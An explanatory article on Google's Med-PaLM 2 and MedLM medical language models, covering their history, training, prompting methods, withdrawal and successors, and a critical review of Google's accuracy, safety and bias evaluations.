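# Med-PaLM 2 and MedLM in clinical use: notes, medical questions, routine tasks and patient safety

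## What are Med-PaLM 2 and MedLM, and what became of them?

Med-PaLM 2 is a large language model that Google tuned for medicine and announced in March 2023. MedLM is the family of commercial models that Google built on it and sold to approved customers from December 2023 to September 2025. Google offered MedLM for answering medical questions from professionals and for drafting summaries and clinical notes from existing records or transcripts. Google has since withdrawn MedLM, and general-purpose models, including Google's Gemini, now do the same work in hospitals.

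### Basic terms

A large language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to continue or answer text one token at a time, where a token is a fragment of about four characters. Such a program is not specifically medical to begin with. *Large language models encode clinical knowledge* (Singhal, Azizi and colleagues, 2023), the paper on the first Med-PaLM, describes these models as systems that people can repurpose for many tasks with very little effort. One common way to do that is fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. For MedLM, the examples were medical questions with their answers, and medical summaries, according to Google Cloud's model card, *MedLM*.

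Most of the important text in a hospital is in the electronic health record, the software record of a patient's notes, orders, results and medicines. A clinical note is an entry in which a clinician records what the patient reported, what the examination found, what is probably wrong and what happens next. Other clinicians act on that note later, often without having met the patient. A "history and physical" is the long note that a doctor typically writes when a patient enters hospital. An after-visit summary is a shorter document that the patient takes home.

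An ambient scribe is software that records a visit and drafts the clinical note from the conversation. The note remains a draft until a clinician reads, corrects and approves it.

Drafts go wrong in three main ways. A hallucination is a statement that nothing in the source supports, such as a normal heart exam recorded for a visit where nobody listened to the heart. An omission leaves out something clinically relevant that is in the source, such as a penicillin allergy mentioned in passing. A misattribution assigns something in the source to the wrong person, time or problem, such as recording a mother's stroke as the patient's. Google's model card for MedLM lists hallucinations and missing information among its safety risks. It doesn't name misattribution, but its broader entry for inaccurate information would cover it.

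### From Med-PaLM to MedLM

Google released the first Med-PaLM paper as a preprint in December 2022, and *Nature* published it on 12 July 2023. Google built Med-PaLM from PaLM, a general model with 540 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). On the project's web page, Google Research describes Med-PaLM as the first AI system to score above 60% on questions in the style of the US medical licensing examination. In the paper, Singhal and colleagues were more cautious, writing that Med-PaLM "remains inferior to clinicians" and that researchers still had many limitations to overcome before anyone could use such models in the clinic.

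By the time *Nature* printed those words, Google had already given some customers a successor, Med-PaLM 2. It had introduced the model in March 2023 at The Check Up, its annual health event, and reported examination scores at the level of expert test takers. On 13 April, *A responsible path to generative AI in healthcare* (Gupta and Waldron, 2023) announced that a select group of Google Cloud customers would receive the model within weeks for limited testing. Google was fairly open in the announcement that it did not yet know what the model would be good for in practice. It suggested that customers might try using it to answer complex medical questions, search unstructured medical texts, draft responses and summarise internal documents.

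The Mayo Clinic, a large non-profit hospital group based in Minnesota, was among the testers, according to *Warner Urges Google to Protect Patients* (2023), a press release from the Office of Sen. Mark R. Warner. The release is about a letter in which the senator asked Google, among other things, to list every hospital that had the model.

Google released MedLM, the commercial version, in two sizes on 13 December 2023. The Fierce Healthcare article *Google unveils MedLM generative AI models for healthcare* named three early testers: HCA Healthcare, one of the largest US hospital chains; Augmedix, which supplies note-drafting software; and BenchSci, which makes software for drug research.

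MedLM-large was the model customers had already tried in the preview, and Google intended it for complex tasks. MedLM-medium was smaller and newer. It was trained on more recent data, accepted longer inputs and could handle more requests in a given time. Becker's Hospital Review noted in *Google rolls out new AI healthcare models* that it was also cheaper.

The two models also differed in how much they could write at once. Google Cloud's developer documentation, *MedLM API*, lists a maximum output of 1,024 tokens for MedLM-large (roughly 600 to 800 words at Google's conversion rate) and 8,192 tokens for MedLM-medium (roughly 5,000 to 6,500 words). MedLM-large was the model for "complex" work, but it could not produce a long summary of a complicated hospital stay in one response, so a customer who needed such summaries had a good reason to choose MedLM-medium.

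Neither model was on open sale. At first, Google offered access only to approved US customers. A hospital or supplier had to apply through its Google account team, then discuss its plans with the product team before using MedLM live. Availability later widened somewhat. Google Cloud's *MedLM models overview* describes general availability for a limited group of customers in the United States, Brazil and Singapore, and a preview for a few others elsewhere. In all locations, the terms allowed the models to be used only for drafts that a professional would review, and ruled out direct patient care.

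In the same overview, Google said that MedLM might perform about as well as plain PaLM on work that needs no specialist medical expertise, and it encouraged customers to try both. It also said that MedLM had no built-in grounding, so the model did not tie its answers to medical sources a reader could check, and that it could not account for changes in medical consensus over time. Customers could already have questioned how long a separate medical model would be worth paying for.

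### The withdrawal

Within three months of the launch, Google's researchers had largely moved to Gemini, the company's newer general family of models, which handles images, audio and video as well as text. In March 2024, *Our progress on generative AI in health* (Matias, 2024) reported that organisations were building on the medical models to streamline nurse handoffs (when one nurse passes information to the next at a change of shift) and to help clinicians with documentation. It also announced an experimental addition, MedLM for Chest X-ray, for a small group of testers. But the new research it described used Gemini, and a version of Gemini tuned for medicine had already beaten Med-PaLM 2 on examination questions.

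MedLM changed little in public after that. Google Cloud's *Vertex AI release notes*, which cover the platform customers used to access the models, record one upgrade on 29 March 2024. Google had reworked the infrastructure behind MedLM-large to make it faster and more stable, and warned that its responses "might be slightly different". A hospital that had tested the model in February could therefore have received slightly different responses in April without changing anything itself.

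On 14 May 2025, Google declared MedLM deprecated, meaning scheduled for removal, and announced that access would end on 29 September 2025. Customers had four and a half months to rebuild whatever they had made with it.

Google gave no reason in that entry and named no replacement, though it usually gives more information in the same log. When it retired several image models, it included a table matching each one to its successor. When it stopped offering LearnLM, a model tuned for education, as a separate product in November 2025, it explained that the latest Gemini models now included LearnLM's abilities and that developers should switch to them. In *Using MedLM with google-genai lib*, a thread on Google's community forum, a developer named arthurbrenno asked whether a newer software library would work with MedLM. Someone replied that MedLM was about to be discontinued. The thread ends with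 the developer asking whether there were any alternatives.

We can only infer the reason, but the most likely one is that general models had caught up. Google's research results with Gemini support this, as does its earlier advice to try the general model alongside the medical one. What happened to LearnLM is a close parallel. Cost and weak demand may also have contributed.

### What took its place

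MedLM customers who wanted to stay with Google could switch to its general Gemini models, which Google runs as a service, or to MedGemma, which customers run themselves.

The Gemini route is the closer match to what MedLM did. *Helping healthcare move from data to agentic action* (Gupta, 2026) describes Gemini Enterprise, a workspace offered to hospitals by March 2026, in which care teams deploy agents, programs that carry out a series of steps towards a goal. Its examples are summarising complex charts and drafting documentation, tasks MedLM was also used for. The main addition is grounding, which means that the agents draw on the organisation's own clinical data and cite it in their answers.

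Google added MedGemma to its model catalogue on 20 May 2025, six days after the notice about MedLM. It is open-weight, so developers can download its parameters and run it on their own machines, which is an attraction for hospitals that want to keep their records on site. Google's *MedGemma 1 model card* describes variants of the general model Gemma 3 with extra training on medical text and images. The smaller variant has 4 billion parameters and the larger ones have 27 billion, a small fraction of the first Med-PaLM's size.

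Google has kept developing this line. *Next generation medical image interpretation with MedGemma 1.5* (Golden and Mahvar, 2026) announced an updated version in January 2026, together with MedASR, an open model that turns medical speech into text. The two models give developers the main components of an ambient scribe. According to the *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), the new version also interprets CT and MRI volumes and understands laboratory reports and health records better than its predecessor.

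MedGemma is a component that a hospital cannot use as it is. Golden and Pilgrim (2025), in *MedGemma*, present the collection it belongs to as a starting point for developers, who must test and adapt the models themselves. According to The Decoder, the licence also requires MedGemma to be approved as a medical device before anyone uses it for direct diagnosis or treatment.

Google's newest offer, Gemini for healthcare, launched on 10 November 2026. It connects to a hospital's existing record, billing and insurance systems. According to *Google launches Gemini for healthcare* (Gioino, 2026), it combines a patient's records from Epic (a record system common in US hospitals) and other sources into a single summary, and flags gaps or conflicts between them. It also prepares prior authorisations, the approvals that insurers require before some treatments, and searches medical guidelines. John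 D'Angelo, an emergency physician by training who heads the New York hospital group Northwell Health, told Gioino that he wants the summaries because he often treated emergency patients without their history. He could order a CT scan without knowing that the patient had already had four for the same condition.

For now the system can read patient records but cannot change them, so a clinician still makes every update and decision. It is available only in preview (Hughes, 2026, *Google Cloud debuts Gemini for healthcare*), to Gemini Enterprise customers (Daws, 2026, *Google Cloud launches Gemini for Healthcare in preview*). HCA Healthcare, which tested MedLM in 2023, is one of the launch customers.

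Gemini for healthcare is specialised in a different way from MedLM, which Google gave up a year earlier. Google made MedLM medical by training the model on medical examples. In *Introducing Gemini for healthcare*, Kurian (2026) argues that a general AI model is not enough for healthcare because the data is scattered. The purpose-built part he describes is a layer around a general agent, which gathers evidence from separate systems and completes a task under human oversight.

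### Why a withdrawn product still matters

MedLM is no longer available, but far more people now rely on software for the tasks it did. Only approved customers could ever use MedLM. Highmark Health, an insurer that also owns hospitals, runs an assistant on Google's technology whose use grew from 1 million prompts to more than 6 million in little over a year, according to Gupta. Much of that is office work, so the figure overstates clinical use, but it gives an idea of how quickly use is growing. Quest Diagnostics, a laboratory company, also uses Gemini to explain test results directly to patients in its app, whereas Google prohibited direct patient use of MedLM.

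The successors still generate text piece by piece and can hallucinate, omit or misattribute information, though newer models may well do so less often. Few hospital studies name MedLM, so most of the evidence on how often drafts contain errors in practice comes from other companies' products that do the same work.

Google's current safeguard is to cite a source for each finding so that a clinician can check it. This should help with hallucinations, because the clinician can see when the record does not support a statement. It helps much less with omissions, because a fact missing from the summary has no citation, and the clinician would have to read the full record to find it.

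## How does Med-PaLM 2 work out an answer?

Google made Med-PaLM 2 by further training its general language model, PaLM 2, on medical questions. To improve its answers, Google's researchers also used several prompting methods, some of which run the model dozens of times on one question. MedLM's programming interface gave customers only the model, so a hospital that wanted these prompting methods had to build them itself.

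Two papers by Singhal, Tu and colleagues describe Med-PaLM 2. The 2023 preprint, *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models*, covers the training and the methods for multiple-choice questions. The 2025 journal version, *Toward expert-level medical question answering with large language models*, adds a method that searches the web.

### From a general model to a medical one

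Before any special medical training, PaLM 2 outperformed PaLM, the basis of the first Med-PaLM, on several general language tests. Singhal and colleagues credit a better mix of training text, an improved training objective and compute-optimal scaling, or choosing the model's size and the amount of training text together to get the most from a given amount of computing power.

The researchers then fine-tuned PaLM 2 on examples that pair an instruction and a question with a good answer, which makes such answers more likely. For the first Med-PaLM, Singhal and colleagues had left the underlying model unchanged to save computing costs and clinicians' time. They trained only a short block of numbers that went in front of every prompt.

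The examples for Med-PaLM 2 came from the training portions of five question sets, in these proportions:

| Question set | Contents | Training examples | Share of the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | Multiple-choice questions in the style of the US licensing examination | 10,178 | 37.5% |
| MedMCQA | Multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance examinations | 182,822 | 37.5% |
| HealthSearchQA | Health questions that people commonly type into a search engine | 45 | 17.6% |
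| LiveQA | Questions that people sent to the US National Library of Medicine | 10 | 3.9% |
| MedicationQA | Consumer questions about medicines | 9 | 3.5% |

The last three sets call for written answers. Together they contribute 64 of the roughly 193,000 examples but make up a quarter of the mixture. By these figures, one HealthSearchQA answer had about 1,900 times the weight of one MedMCQA question.

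Singhal and colleagues first set each dataset's share of the training mixture in proportion to its size, then gave extra weight to the datasets with more high-quality examples of varied tasks. They chose the final mixture by experiment, based partly on how well the model answered multiple-choice questions held back from training.

Physicians wrote the long answers. For the first Med-PaLM, five clinicians in the US and UK wrote sample answers to questions from the same three sources and kept 65 examples. The 64 used for Med-PaLM 2 are probably much the same set. The clinicians discarded questions they could not answer ideally, for instance because nobody knew the necessary information. That is a sensible way to get clean examples, but it may have left the model with few demonstrations of how to say that evidence is missing.

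The name Med-PaLM 2 normally refers to the "unified" model, which the researchers trained on this whole mixture. They also trained a variant only on multiple-choice questions, and it did better on such questions. Google's best-known figure, 86.5% on MedQA, came from a version trained on MedQA alone, with no training in answering patients' questions. The unified model scored 85.4%.

### Many attempts at one question

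The remaining methods change only the prompt and the number of times the model runs, not the model's parameters. Several of them rely on randomness. A setting called temperature controls how often the model picks a token other than the most probable one. At zero, the model nearly always writes the same answer to the same prompt, and at higher values its answers vary.

Few-shot prompting puts a few solved questions before the new one, so that the model continues the pattern. Chain-of-thought prompting adds a step-by-step explanation to each solved question. The model then writes its own explanation before it answers. Each new token depends on the text so far, so the answer depends on that explanation.

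When Singhal and colleagues tried chain-of-thought prompting on Flan-PaLM, the general model on which the first Med-PaLM was built, it did no better than plain few-shot prompting. They suspected that a single sampled explanation was often not the best one available. Self-consistency addresses this by sampling 11 explanations, each with its own answer, and returning the most common answer.

Ensemble refinement, which the team introduced with Med-PaLM 2, begins with the same 11 samples but puts them to more use. A simplified exam question shows the difference:

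A man with bladder cancer has ringing in his ears a week after his first chemotherapy. How does the drug that caused the ringing attack the cancer?

- (A) It blocks the cell's machinery for breaking down proteins.
- (B) It locks the cell's internal scaffolding in place.
- (C) It generates free radicals.
- (D) It cross-links DNA.

The drug is cisplatin and the answer is D. The question is about the cancer, but C is tempting because free radicals help to explain how cisplatin damages hearing.

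In a made-up run, six of the 11 explanations get only as far as the hearing damage and end with answer C. The other five continue to the tumour and end with answer D. Self-consistency counts only the answers, so it returns C regardless of how good each explanation is.

Ensemble refinement puts all 11 explanations back into the prompt with the original question, and the model writes a fresh explanation and answer. The prompt presents the explanations as students' attempts, some of which may be wrong. Only five of them include the point that the question concerns the tumour, but the model can now use it. The researchers run this second stage 33 times and take the most common answer. If 24 runs give D and nine give C, the final answer is D.

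The more elaborate prompting methods usually improved accuracy. On MedQA, the unified model's accuracy rose from 79.7% with few-shot prompting to 83.7% with self-consistency and 85.4% with ensemble refinement. But on two of the nine question sets that Singhal and colleagues tested, few-shot prompting beat both of the other methods.

More attempts help most with errors that vary from one attempt to the next, and much less with false information the model learned in training. If PaLM 2 learned an outdated dose, most of the 11 samples will probably repeat it, so the vote will probably select it.

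Low agreement among sampled answers can also warn that the chosen answer may be wrong. Singhal and colleagues sampled 41 answers per question from Flan-PaLM and withheld the answer where agreement was low. When they withheld 45% of the answers, accuracy on the remaining MedQA questions reached 82.5%, compared with the model's best result of 67.6% on the full set. A hospital system that samples several answers per question could similarly send a question to a person when the answers disagree.

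Ensemble refinement takes a lot of computation because it runs the model 44 times for each question, so the researchers used it only for multiple-choice tests. It does not need a fixed list of options, so it could in principle merge several drafts into one better written answer, but they did not try this. For the consumer health questions that physicians later rated, they used a simple prompt and a temperature of zero.

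### Chain of retrieval

None of these methods can supply a fact that the model lacks. This became a problem with questions that specialists had sent to a consultation service at Stanford Medicine while treating patients, because even a specialist often has to look things up to answer them. Singhal and colleagues therefore devised chain of retrieval, which checks a first answer against documents from the web and then writes a new one.

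Suppose a doctor has a patient on dialysis with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that can lead to strokes. The doctor asks whether apixaban or warfarin, two drugs that prevent blood clots, is the better choice. The method has six steps, and the findings in this example are only illustrative.

1. Med-PaLM 2 answers from the question alone, with no solved examples in the prompt. It recommends apixaban, on the grounds that it causes less major bleeding and prevents more strokes.
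2. The model splits this answer into separate claims, here one about bleeding and one about strokes.
3. It writes search queries for the claims, such as "apixaban warfarin dialysis major bleeding".
4. Google Search returns relevant studies and websites.
5. The model summarises each document separately. Several observational studies report less bleeding with apixaban, but the randomised trials are too small to settle the question of strokes.
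6. The model receives the original question and all the summaries, and writes the final answer. It still favours apixaban because of the bleeding, but it now adds that the evidence on strokes is weak.

The prompt for the last step leaves out the first answer. Singhal and colleagues found this important because it stops the model from anchoring on what it wrote before it had any sources. If the prompt included the first answer, the model might well repeat that apixaban prevents more strokes, whatever the summaries contain. The model could still make that claim from its training, so the method reduces the risk of an unsupported claim but doesn't remove it.

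The first answer still influences the final one indirectly, because it determines what the model searches for. For example, some dialysis patients might do best on neither drug. If the first answer doesn't raise that possibility, the model may not search for it, and the final answer could be well sourced but omit the most important point.

The more common approach is retrieval-augmented generation, which starts its search from the question. According to *Demystifying Large Language Models for Medicine*, a search engine finds relevant documents and adds them to the prompt, which can reduce hallucinations and make up for outdated knowledge. *Design and Evaluation of a Source-Grounded Medical LLM for Clinical Decision Support* describes a version that searches a fixed library. The system turns the question and each passage into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. It then scores each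 passage by cosine similarity, which measures how closely the passage's list points in the same direction as the question's, and gives the model the highest-scoring passages.

Hospital staff can vet a fixed library in advance, which they can't do with the open web, but someone has to keep it up to date.

It is hard to tell how much chain of retrieval improved Med-PaLM 2's answers. The team tested it on 20 questions in a pilot and compared the results with physicians' answers, but did not report a comparison with Med-PaLM 2's answers without searching. They left training the model on the individual steps for future work. The method is also slower than producing a single answer, because it runs the model 14 times when it uses ten documents.

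### What MedLM customers received

MedLM launched more than a year before the journal version of the Med-PaLM 2 paper, which included chain of retrieval. Google Cloud acknowledged gaps in grounding and in keeping up with medical consensus. In the first Med-PaLM paper, Singhal and colleagues had already named both as areas that needed more research. A model trained on text from before a certain date can reflect the consensus of that time, and will continue to do so after the guidelines change.

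A customer's software sent MedLM text with a few settings, such as temperature and maximum length, and received text back. The request had no separate place for documents and no option to search. The response had a citations field, but only for text that the model had reproduced from elsewhere. According to Google Cloud, the field's contents include a web address and a licence, and possible sources include news websites and code repositories. This information is useful for copyright, but it is not evidence for a medical claim. In Google's own sample, the model explains what causes ringworm and adds that surgery is sometimes necessary to remove infected hair or nails, but the citation list is empty.

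The sample prompt for multiple-choice questions in Google Cloud's *Create MedLM prompts* contains four solved questions with explanations, followed by a fifth for the model to answer. It uses few-shot prompting with chain of thought in a single call, without repeated sampling, a vote or ensemble refinement.

A capable customer could have added self-consistency, which needs only 11 calls to the model and a count of the answers, and a hospital could have put passages from its own guidelines into the prompt. But the customer would have needed to check the temperature setting. MedLM's default was 0.2, while the first Med-PaLM team had sampled at 0.7. Lower temperatures make the answers more alike, and a vote among 11 nearly identical answers is of little use. Any hospital that only sent its question to MedLM was using a more basic system than the one that achieved the best published scores.

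Beyond the training described in the papers, Google trained MedLM on licensed private datasets of medical notes and transcripts so that it could write summaries and other documents. Google first removed details that could identify patients. According to Google Cloud's model card, the training tasks included simplifying medical text, and Google never used its cloud customers' data to train the models.

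This additional training probably mattered more to most hospitals than the exam questions, since drafting summaries was one of MedLM's two main uses. It is also the part Google disclosed least about. The model card doesn't give the number of notes or transcripts used, or their share of the training. For details of training and evaluation, it refers customers to the 2023 preprint, which covers only question answering. Hospitals that wanted to know how well MedLM summarised patient records had to test it themselves.

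## How accurate were its answers in Google's own tests?

Med-PaLM 2 answered about 86% of MedQA questions correctly, roughly the same as the best general model of its time. Physicians who compared its written answers with those of other physicians usually preferred the model's, but found more inaccurate or irrelevant material in them. Google also tested the model on 20 real questions from hospital specialists, too few to show whether its answers were as safe as a doctor's.

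When *Nature Medicine* published the study in January 2025, the model was nearly two years old and most of these results had already appeared in the 2023 preprint. Alphabet, Google's parent company, funded the study and employs most of its authors.

### Exam questions

The test portion of MedQA has 1,273 questions with four options each.

| Model | Prompting | MedQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Med-PaLM 2, tuned only on MedQA | Best of several methods | 86.5% |
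| GPT-4-base | Five solved examples | 86.1% |
| Med-PaLM 2, unified model | Ensemble refinement (44 runs per question) | 85.4% |
| GPT-4 as released | Five solved examples | 81.4% |
| Med-PaLM 2, unified model | Five solved examples | 79.7% |

GPT-4-base is GPT-4 before OpenAI trained it to follow instructions and avoid unsafe output. It had no medical tuning. In *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems*, Nori, King and colleagues (2023) deliberately gave it simple prompts and had it answer with a single letter, without writing out its reasoning.

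Med-PaLM 2's 86.5% and GPT-4-base's 86.1% differ by five questions. The 95% confidence intervals, which show how far chance alone could have shifted each score, are 84.5% to 88.3% for Med-PaLM 2 and 84.1% to 88.0% for GPT-4-base, so the test can't show which model is more accurate. With similarly simple prompts, the unified Med-PaLM 2 scored more than six points below GPT-4-base. Medical tuning may well have improved PaLM 2, but a strong general model could score about as well on this exam without it.

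In Google's favour, GPT-4-base was not on general sale. The GPT-4 that customers could use scored 81.4%, and Nori and colleagues suggest that safety training had lowered its score by a few points. A hospital that compared the available models with simple prompts would have seen little difference between them.

Google described Med-PaLM 2's exam scores as expert level. That is fair for MedQA, where *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) puts human experts at 87%. The best of the current models tested in the paper reaches 94.7%. On MedMCQA, the Indian entrance questions, the paper puts experts at 90%, but Med-PaLM 2 scored 72.3%.

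Exam questions are also easier because they list the possible answers, which patients don't do. When Nananukul and Kejriwal removed the options from three sets of exam questions, including MedQA, the average accuracy of 12 current models fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. The two models with the largest falls were versions of Google's MedGemma, the only medically specialised models in the group. Some of the drop probably comes from questions that have several defensible answers without the options. The researchers did not test Med-PaLM 2, so we don't know how much it relied on the options.

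### Were the test questions in the training data?

A model can answer a question correctly because it saw the question and its answer in training. This is called contamination, and it is a concern here because MedQA is public and Google trained PaLM 2 on a large amount of web text.

Singhal and colleagues searched PaLM 2's training text for every multiple-choice test question. They counted a question as overlapping if all of it, or at least 512 consecutive characters of it, appeared in any document. They left the answer options out of the search because websites order and format them differently.

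Only 12 of the 1,273 MedQA questions overlapped with the training data. The unified model got 11 of those right and scored 85.3% on the rest, compared with 85.4% overall. The researchers then repeated the search with a threshold of 120 characters, which flagged 142 questions. The model scored 85.9% on those and 85.3% on the others. Word-for-word copies therefore explain almost none of the MedQA score.

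The results on other tests were less reassuring. About a fifth of the MedMCQA questions overlapped, and the model scored 75.0% on those against 70.5% on the rest. In the professional medicine part of MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, the 120-character search flagged more than half of the questions. The model scored 94.6% on them and 84.6% on the others. Chance does not easily explain either gap, judging by the intervals Singhal and colleagues give, although their text counts only one significant difference for the 120-character search. The gaps may also arise because the questions people copy most often are easier.

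The check has three main limits:

- It finds only exact text, so it would miss a paraphrase, a translation or a discussion of the same case in different words.
- It doesn't show whether the correct answer appeared alongside the question. The researchers acknowledge that the gap could be larger for questions where it did.
- It covers the text that PaLM 2 learned from, and not the later fine-tuning. Google kept the test questions separate from the fine-tuning questions, but the variant that scored 86.5% had still practised on thousands of questions of the same kind.

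Google could not run this search for GPT-4 because OpenAI has not published the training data. Nori and colleagues tried to get GPT-4 to reproduce exam questions almost word for word. They found no sign that it had memorised official licensing practice materials, which are behind a paywall, and it still scored about 87% on them. That makes leaked questions a less likely explanation for its MedQA score, but they note that a model may have seen a question that it fails to reproduce.

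Nananukul and Kejriwal used a third method, showing current models only the answer options and asking them to write the missing question. The best models recreated about a quarter of the questions. On average, the models were 7.4 points more accurate on the questions they could recreate, but most of their correct answers were to questions they could not. They may also have guessed some of the recreated questions from unusual answer options. Familiarity with the questions probably raises current models' scores a little, and something similar could be true of Med-PaLM 2.

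### Written answers to patients' questions

Google had physicians rate the written answers, first on 140 questions from the public that it had also used for the first Med-PaLM. The physicians rated each answer separately on 12 points, without knowing who or what had written it. They judged that the answer agreed with medical consensus in 91.7% of ratings of Med-PaLM 2's answers and 92.1% of ratings of physicians' answers. None of the differences between the two was statistically significant, and Singhal and colleagues concluded that the test was too small to detect differences of the size they saw.

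Google's researchers then compared answers directly on a larger set of 1,066 questions. Most were ones that people type into a search engine, such as whether incontinence can be cured. Physicians had written answers for a lay reader, with no time limit, and could consult reference works. Another physician then saw the physician's answer and Med-PaLM 2's in random order and chose between them on nine points, or declared a tie. The raters came from a pool of 15 physicians in the United States, the United Kingdom and India.

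| Which answer... | Med-PaLM 2 | Physician | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| better reflects medical consensus? | 72.9% | 11.8% | 15.3% |
| shows better reading comprehension? | 56.9% | 9.6% | 33.5% |
| shows better recall of knowledge? | 80.1% | 8.8% | 11.2% |
| shows better reasoning? | 73.0% | 8.4% | 18.6% |
| omits more important information? | 6.3% | 64.0% | 29.7% |
| shows more demographic bias? | 1.3% | 4.3% | 94.3% |
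| could cause more severe harm? | 6.4% | 41.8% | 51.8% |
| is more likely to cause harm? | 6.7% | 44.5% | 48.8% |
| has more inaccurate or irrelevant content? | 26.6% | 14.1% | 59.4% |

Med-PaLM 2 did better on the first eight points and worse on the last. All nine differences were statistically significant.

The 72.9% for consensus is the share of pairs in which the rater preferred the model's answer, not the share of its answers that were correct. The figures on harm also come from comparing pairs, where one answer can be rated worse even if both are fairly safe, so they don't mean that nearly half of the physicians' answers were dangerous. When raters judged answers one at a time in the set of 140, they considered harm unlikely in 97.1% of ratings for physicians and 95.5% for Med-PaLM 2.

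The last row counts inaccurate and irrelevant content together, so it treats a wrong dose and a harmless but unnecessary paragraph as the same fault. For the 140 questions, raters found inaccurate or irrelevant content in 10.0% of ratings for Med-PaLM 2 and 2.9% for physicians. The rates for signs of wrongly recalled knowledge were closer, at 6.7% and 5.0%. This suggests that much of Med-PaLM 2's extra content was irrelevant rather than wrong, though the sample is too small to be confident.

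For the journal version, Singhal and colleagues also compared Med-PaLM 2 with GPT-3.5 and a January 2024 version of GPT-4 on the 140 questions. Physicians rated the models similarly on most points, but judged Med-PaLM 2's answers less biased and less likely to cause harm. This is the paper's best evidence that medical tuning improved the answers in ways that exam scores don't measure.

### How much did length matter?

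In the set of 140 questions, Med-PaLM 2's answers had a median length of 794 characters, compared with 337.5 for the physicians' answers. The longest physician answer was 615 characters, so more than half of the model's answers were longer than any physician's. Singhal and colleagues don't give answer lengths for the set of 1,066 questions, but those questions came from the same sources as the 140.

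Length is a confounder here because it could make raters prefer the model's answers even if the model knew no more than the physicians. A longer answer has room for more relevant facts and warnings, so it will usually seem more knowledgeable and omit less, but it also has more room for mistakes and digressions. The table fits this pattern well, since the model did much better than the physicians on recall and omissions but worse on unwanted content. Length may also have undermined the blinding, since a rater who had seen a few pairs could probably guess which answer came from the model.

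The first Med-PaLM showed a similar trade-off. After Google tuned it on clinicians' sample answers, the share of its answers that omitted important information fell from 47.6% to 15.3%, while the share with inappropriate or incorrect content rose from 16.1% to 18.7%. Singhal and colleagues suggested that the tuning led the model to write more detailed answers, which omit less but are more likely to contain errors.

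However, length probably doesn't fully explain Med-PaLM 2's results. Its answers were also longer than those of the first Med-PaLM, which had a median of 565.5 characters. Yet in direct comparisons, physicians judged that Med-PaLM 2's answer had more inaccurate or irrelevant content in 18.4% of pairs, and that the older model's did in 21.5%. That difference could be chance, but if Med-PaLM 2's answers had been longer without containing more medical knowledge, we would expect physicians to have judged them worse than the older model's on this measure.

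Asking the physicians for longer answers, or the model for shorter ones, would have made the test fairer. Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that length may have helped the model, but they report no such test. They also say that the best length depends on the situation. If someone asks whether a symptom is worrying, for example, it may be better to ask about their medical history than to list every possible cause. Neither the model nor the physicians could ask questions in the evaluation.

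### Questions designed to cause trouble

Google tested the model on 240 adversarial questions, which it wrote to draw out harmful or biased answers. Of these, 58 covered general topics such as drug use, suicide and medical misinformation. The other 182 concerned health equity, meaning the absence of unfair and avoidable differences in health between groups of people. Many of the equity questions contained spelling mistakes, unclear requests or a prejudiced assumption.

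Four physicians rated each answer to the adversarial questions. They judged the risk of harm low in 90.6% of ratings for Med-PaLM 2, against 79.4% for the first Med-PaLM, and the newer model was significantly better on every other measure. But Singhal and colleagues report that its answers agreed with medical consensus in only 76.9% of ratings, compared with 91.7% for the 140 ordinary questions. Google didn't collect physicians' answers to the adversarial questions, so the model can't be compared with doctors on them.

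Google researchers then examined bias more closely. Pfohl, Cole-Lewis and colleagues (2024), in *A toolbox for surfacing health equity harms and biases*, assembled seven sets of questions, which include the 182 above, and collected 17,099 ratings. Their raters were 11 physicians, nine health equity experts and 262 members of the US public. They looked for six kinds of bias:

- information that is wrong for some groups
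- advice that leaves some groups out
- stereotypes
- explanations that ignore social causes of poor health
- failure to challenge a prejudiced question
- answers that could deprive some groups of information or care.

The equity experts reported bias in 12.6% of Med-PaLM 2's answers to the seven sets, compared with 3.0% of its answers to ordinary health searches. The physicians' rate for the seven sets was similar, at 14.1%. But on a mixture of ordinary and adversarial questions, the experts reported bias in 22.0% of ratings and the physicians in only 7.8%. Members of the public reported more bias than either group, and younger people reported more than older people.

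The researchers also wrote pairs of questions that differed only in a detail such as the patient's race, sex or location. In some pairs that detail should change the answer, since a fever, for example, suggests different diseases in different countries, but in others it should make no difference. Physicians saw bias in 12.7% of the handwritten pairs, and equity experts saw it in 18.3%.

These figures don't estimate how often the model would show bias in everyday use, because the questions were deliberately difficult and the researchers based some of them on Med-PaLM 2's earlier failures. The raters also missed some errors. Pfohl and colleagues tried nine questions that an earlier study had used to look for false beliefs about race in medicine. Med-PaLM 2 repeated the myth that Black and white patients differ in skin thickness, and only one of five physicians and one of five equity experts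 flagged it. The model also recommended older formulas for kidney function that adjust for race, although newer formulas without the adjustment have replaced them, and most raters reported no bias there either.

One possible reason is fatigue. The median physician rated 344 items and spent a little over a minute on each. That is little time to check a medical answer for six kinds of bias, and some of these errors are hard to spot without specialist knowledge.

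### Twenty questions from the bedside

The test closest to hospital work used questions that specialists had submitted to Stanford's consultation service in 2017 and 2018. Removing those that depended on Stanford's own data reduced the original 100 questions to 66, and three clinicians with no access to Med-PaLM 2 chose 20 of these. The model answered with chain of retrieval, the web-search method that MedLM did not include, so the results don't directly describe the product hospitals could buy.

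For each question, a specialist in the relevant field and a generalist physician also each wrote an answer. Both could use references and take as long as they liked. One other specialist and 11 other generalists then ranked the three answers by usefulness, without knowing their source.

Specialists preferred the model's answer to the generalist's 65% of the time, while generalists liked the two about equally. Both groups preferred the specialist's answer to the model's about 60% of the time. This ranking is plausible, but the sample is very small. One specialist rated each of the 20 questions, so 65% means 13 questions. The 95% confidence interval is about 41% to 85%, so specialists may have had no preference between the model's answers and the generalists'.

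The raters also judged whether each answer contained anything so incorrect that it could harm a patient. For the generalists, Singhal and colleagues counted an answer as harmless if more than 80% of the raters (at least nine of the 11) agreed.

| Author of the answer | Harmless according to generalists | Harmless according to specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Med-PaLM 2 | 16 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
| Generalist physician | 17 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
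| Specialist physician | 15 of 20 | 18 of 20 |

The pilot found no detectable difference in safety between Med-PaLM 2 and physicians. This is a much weaker result than the claim in the paper's abstract that both groups rated Med-PaLM 2 as safe as physicians.

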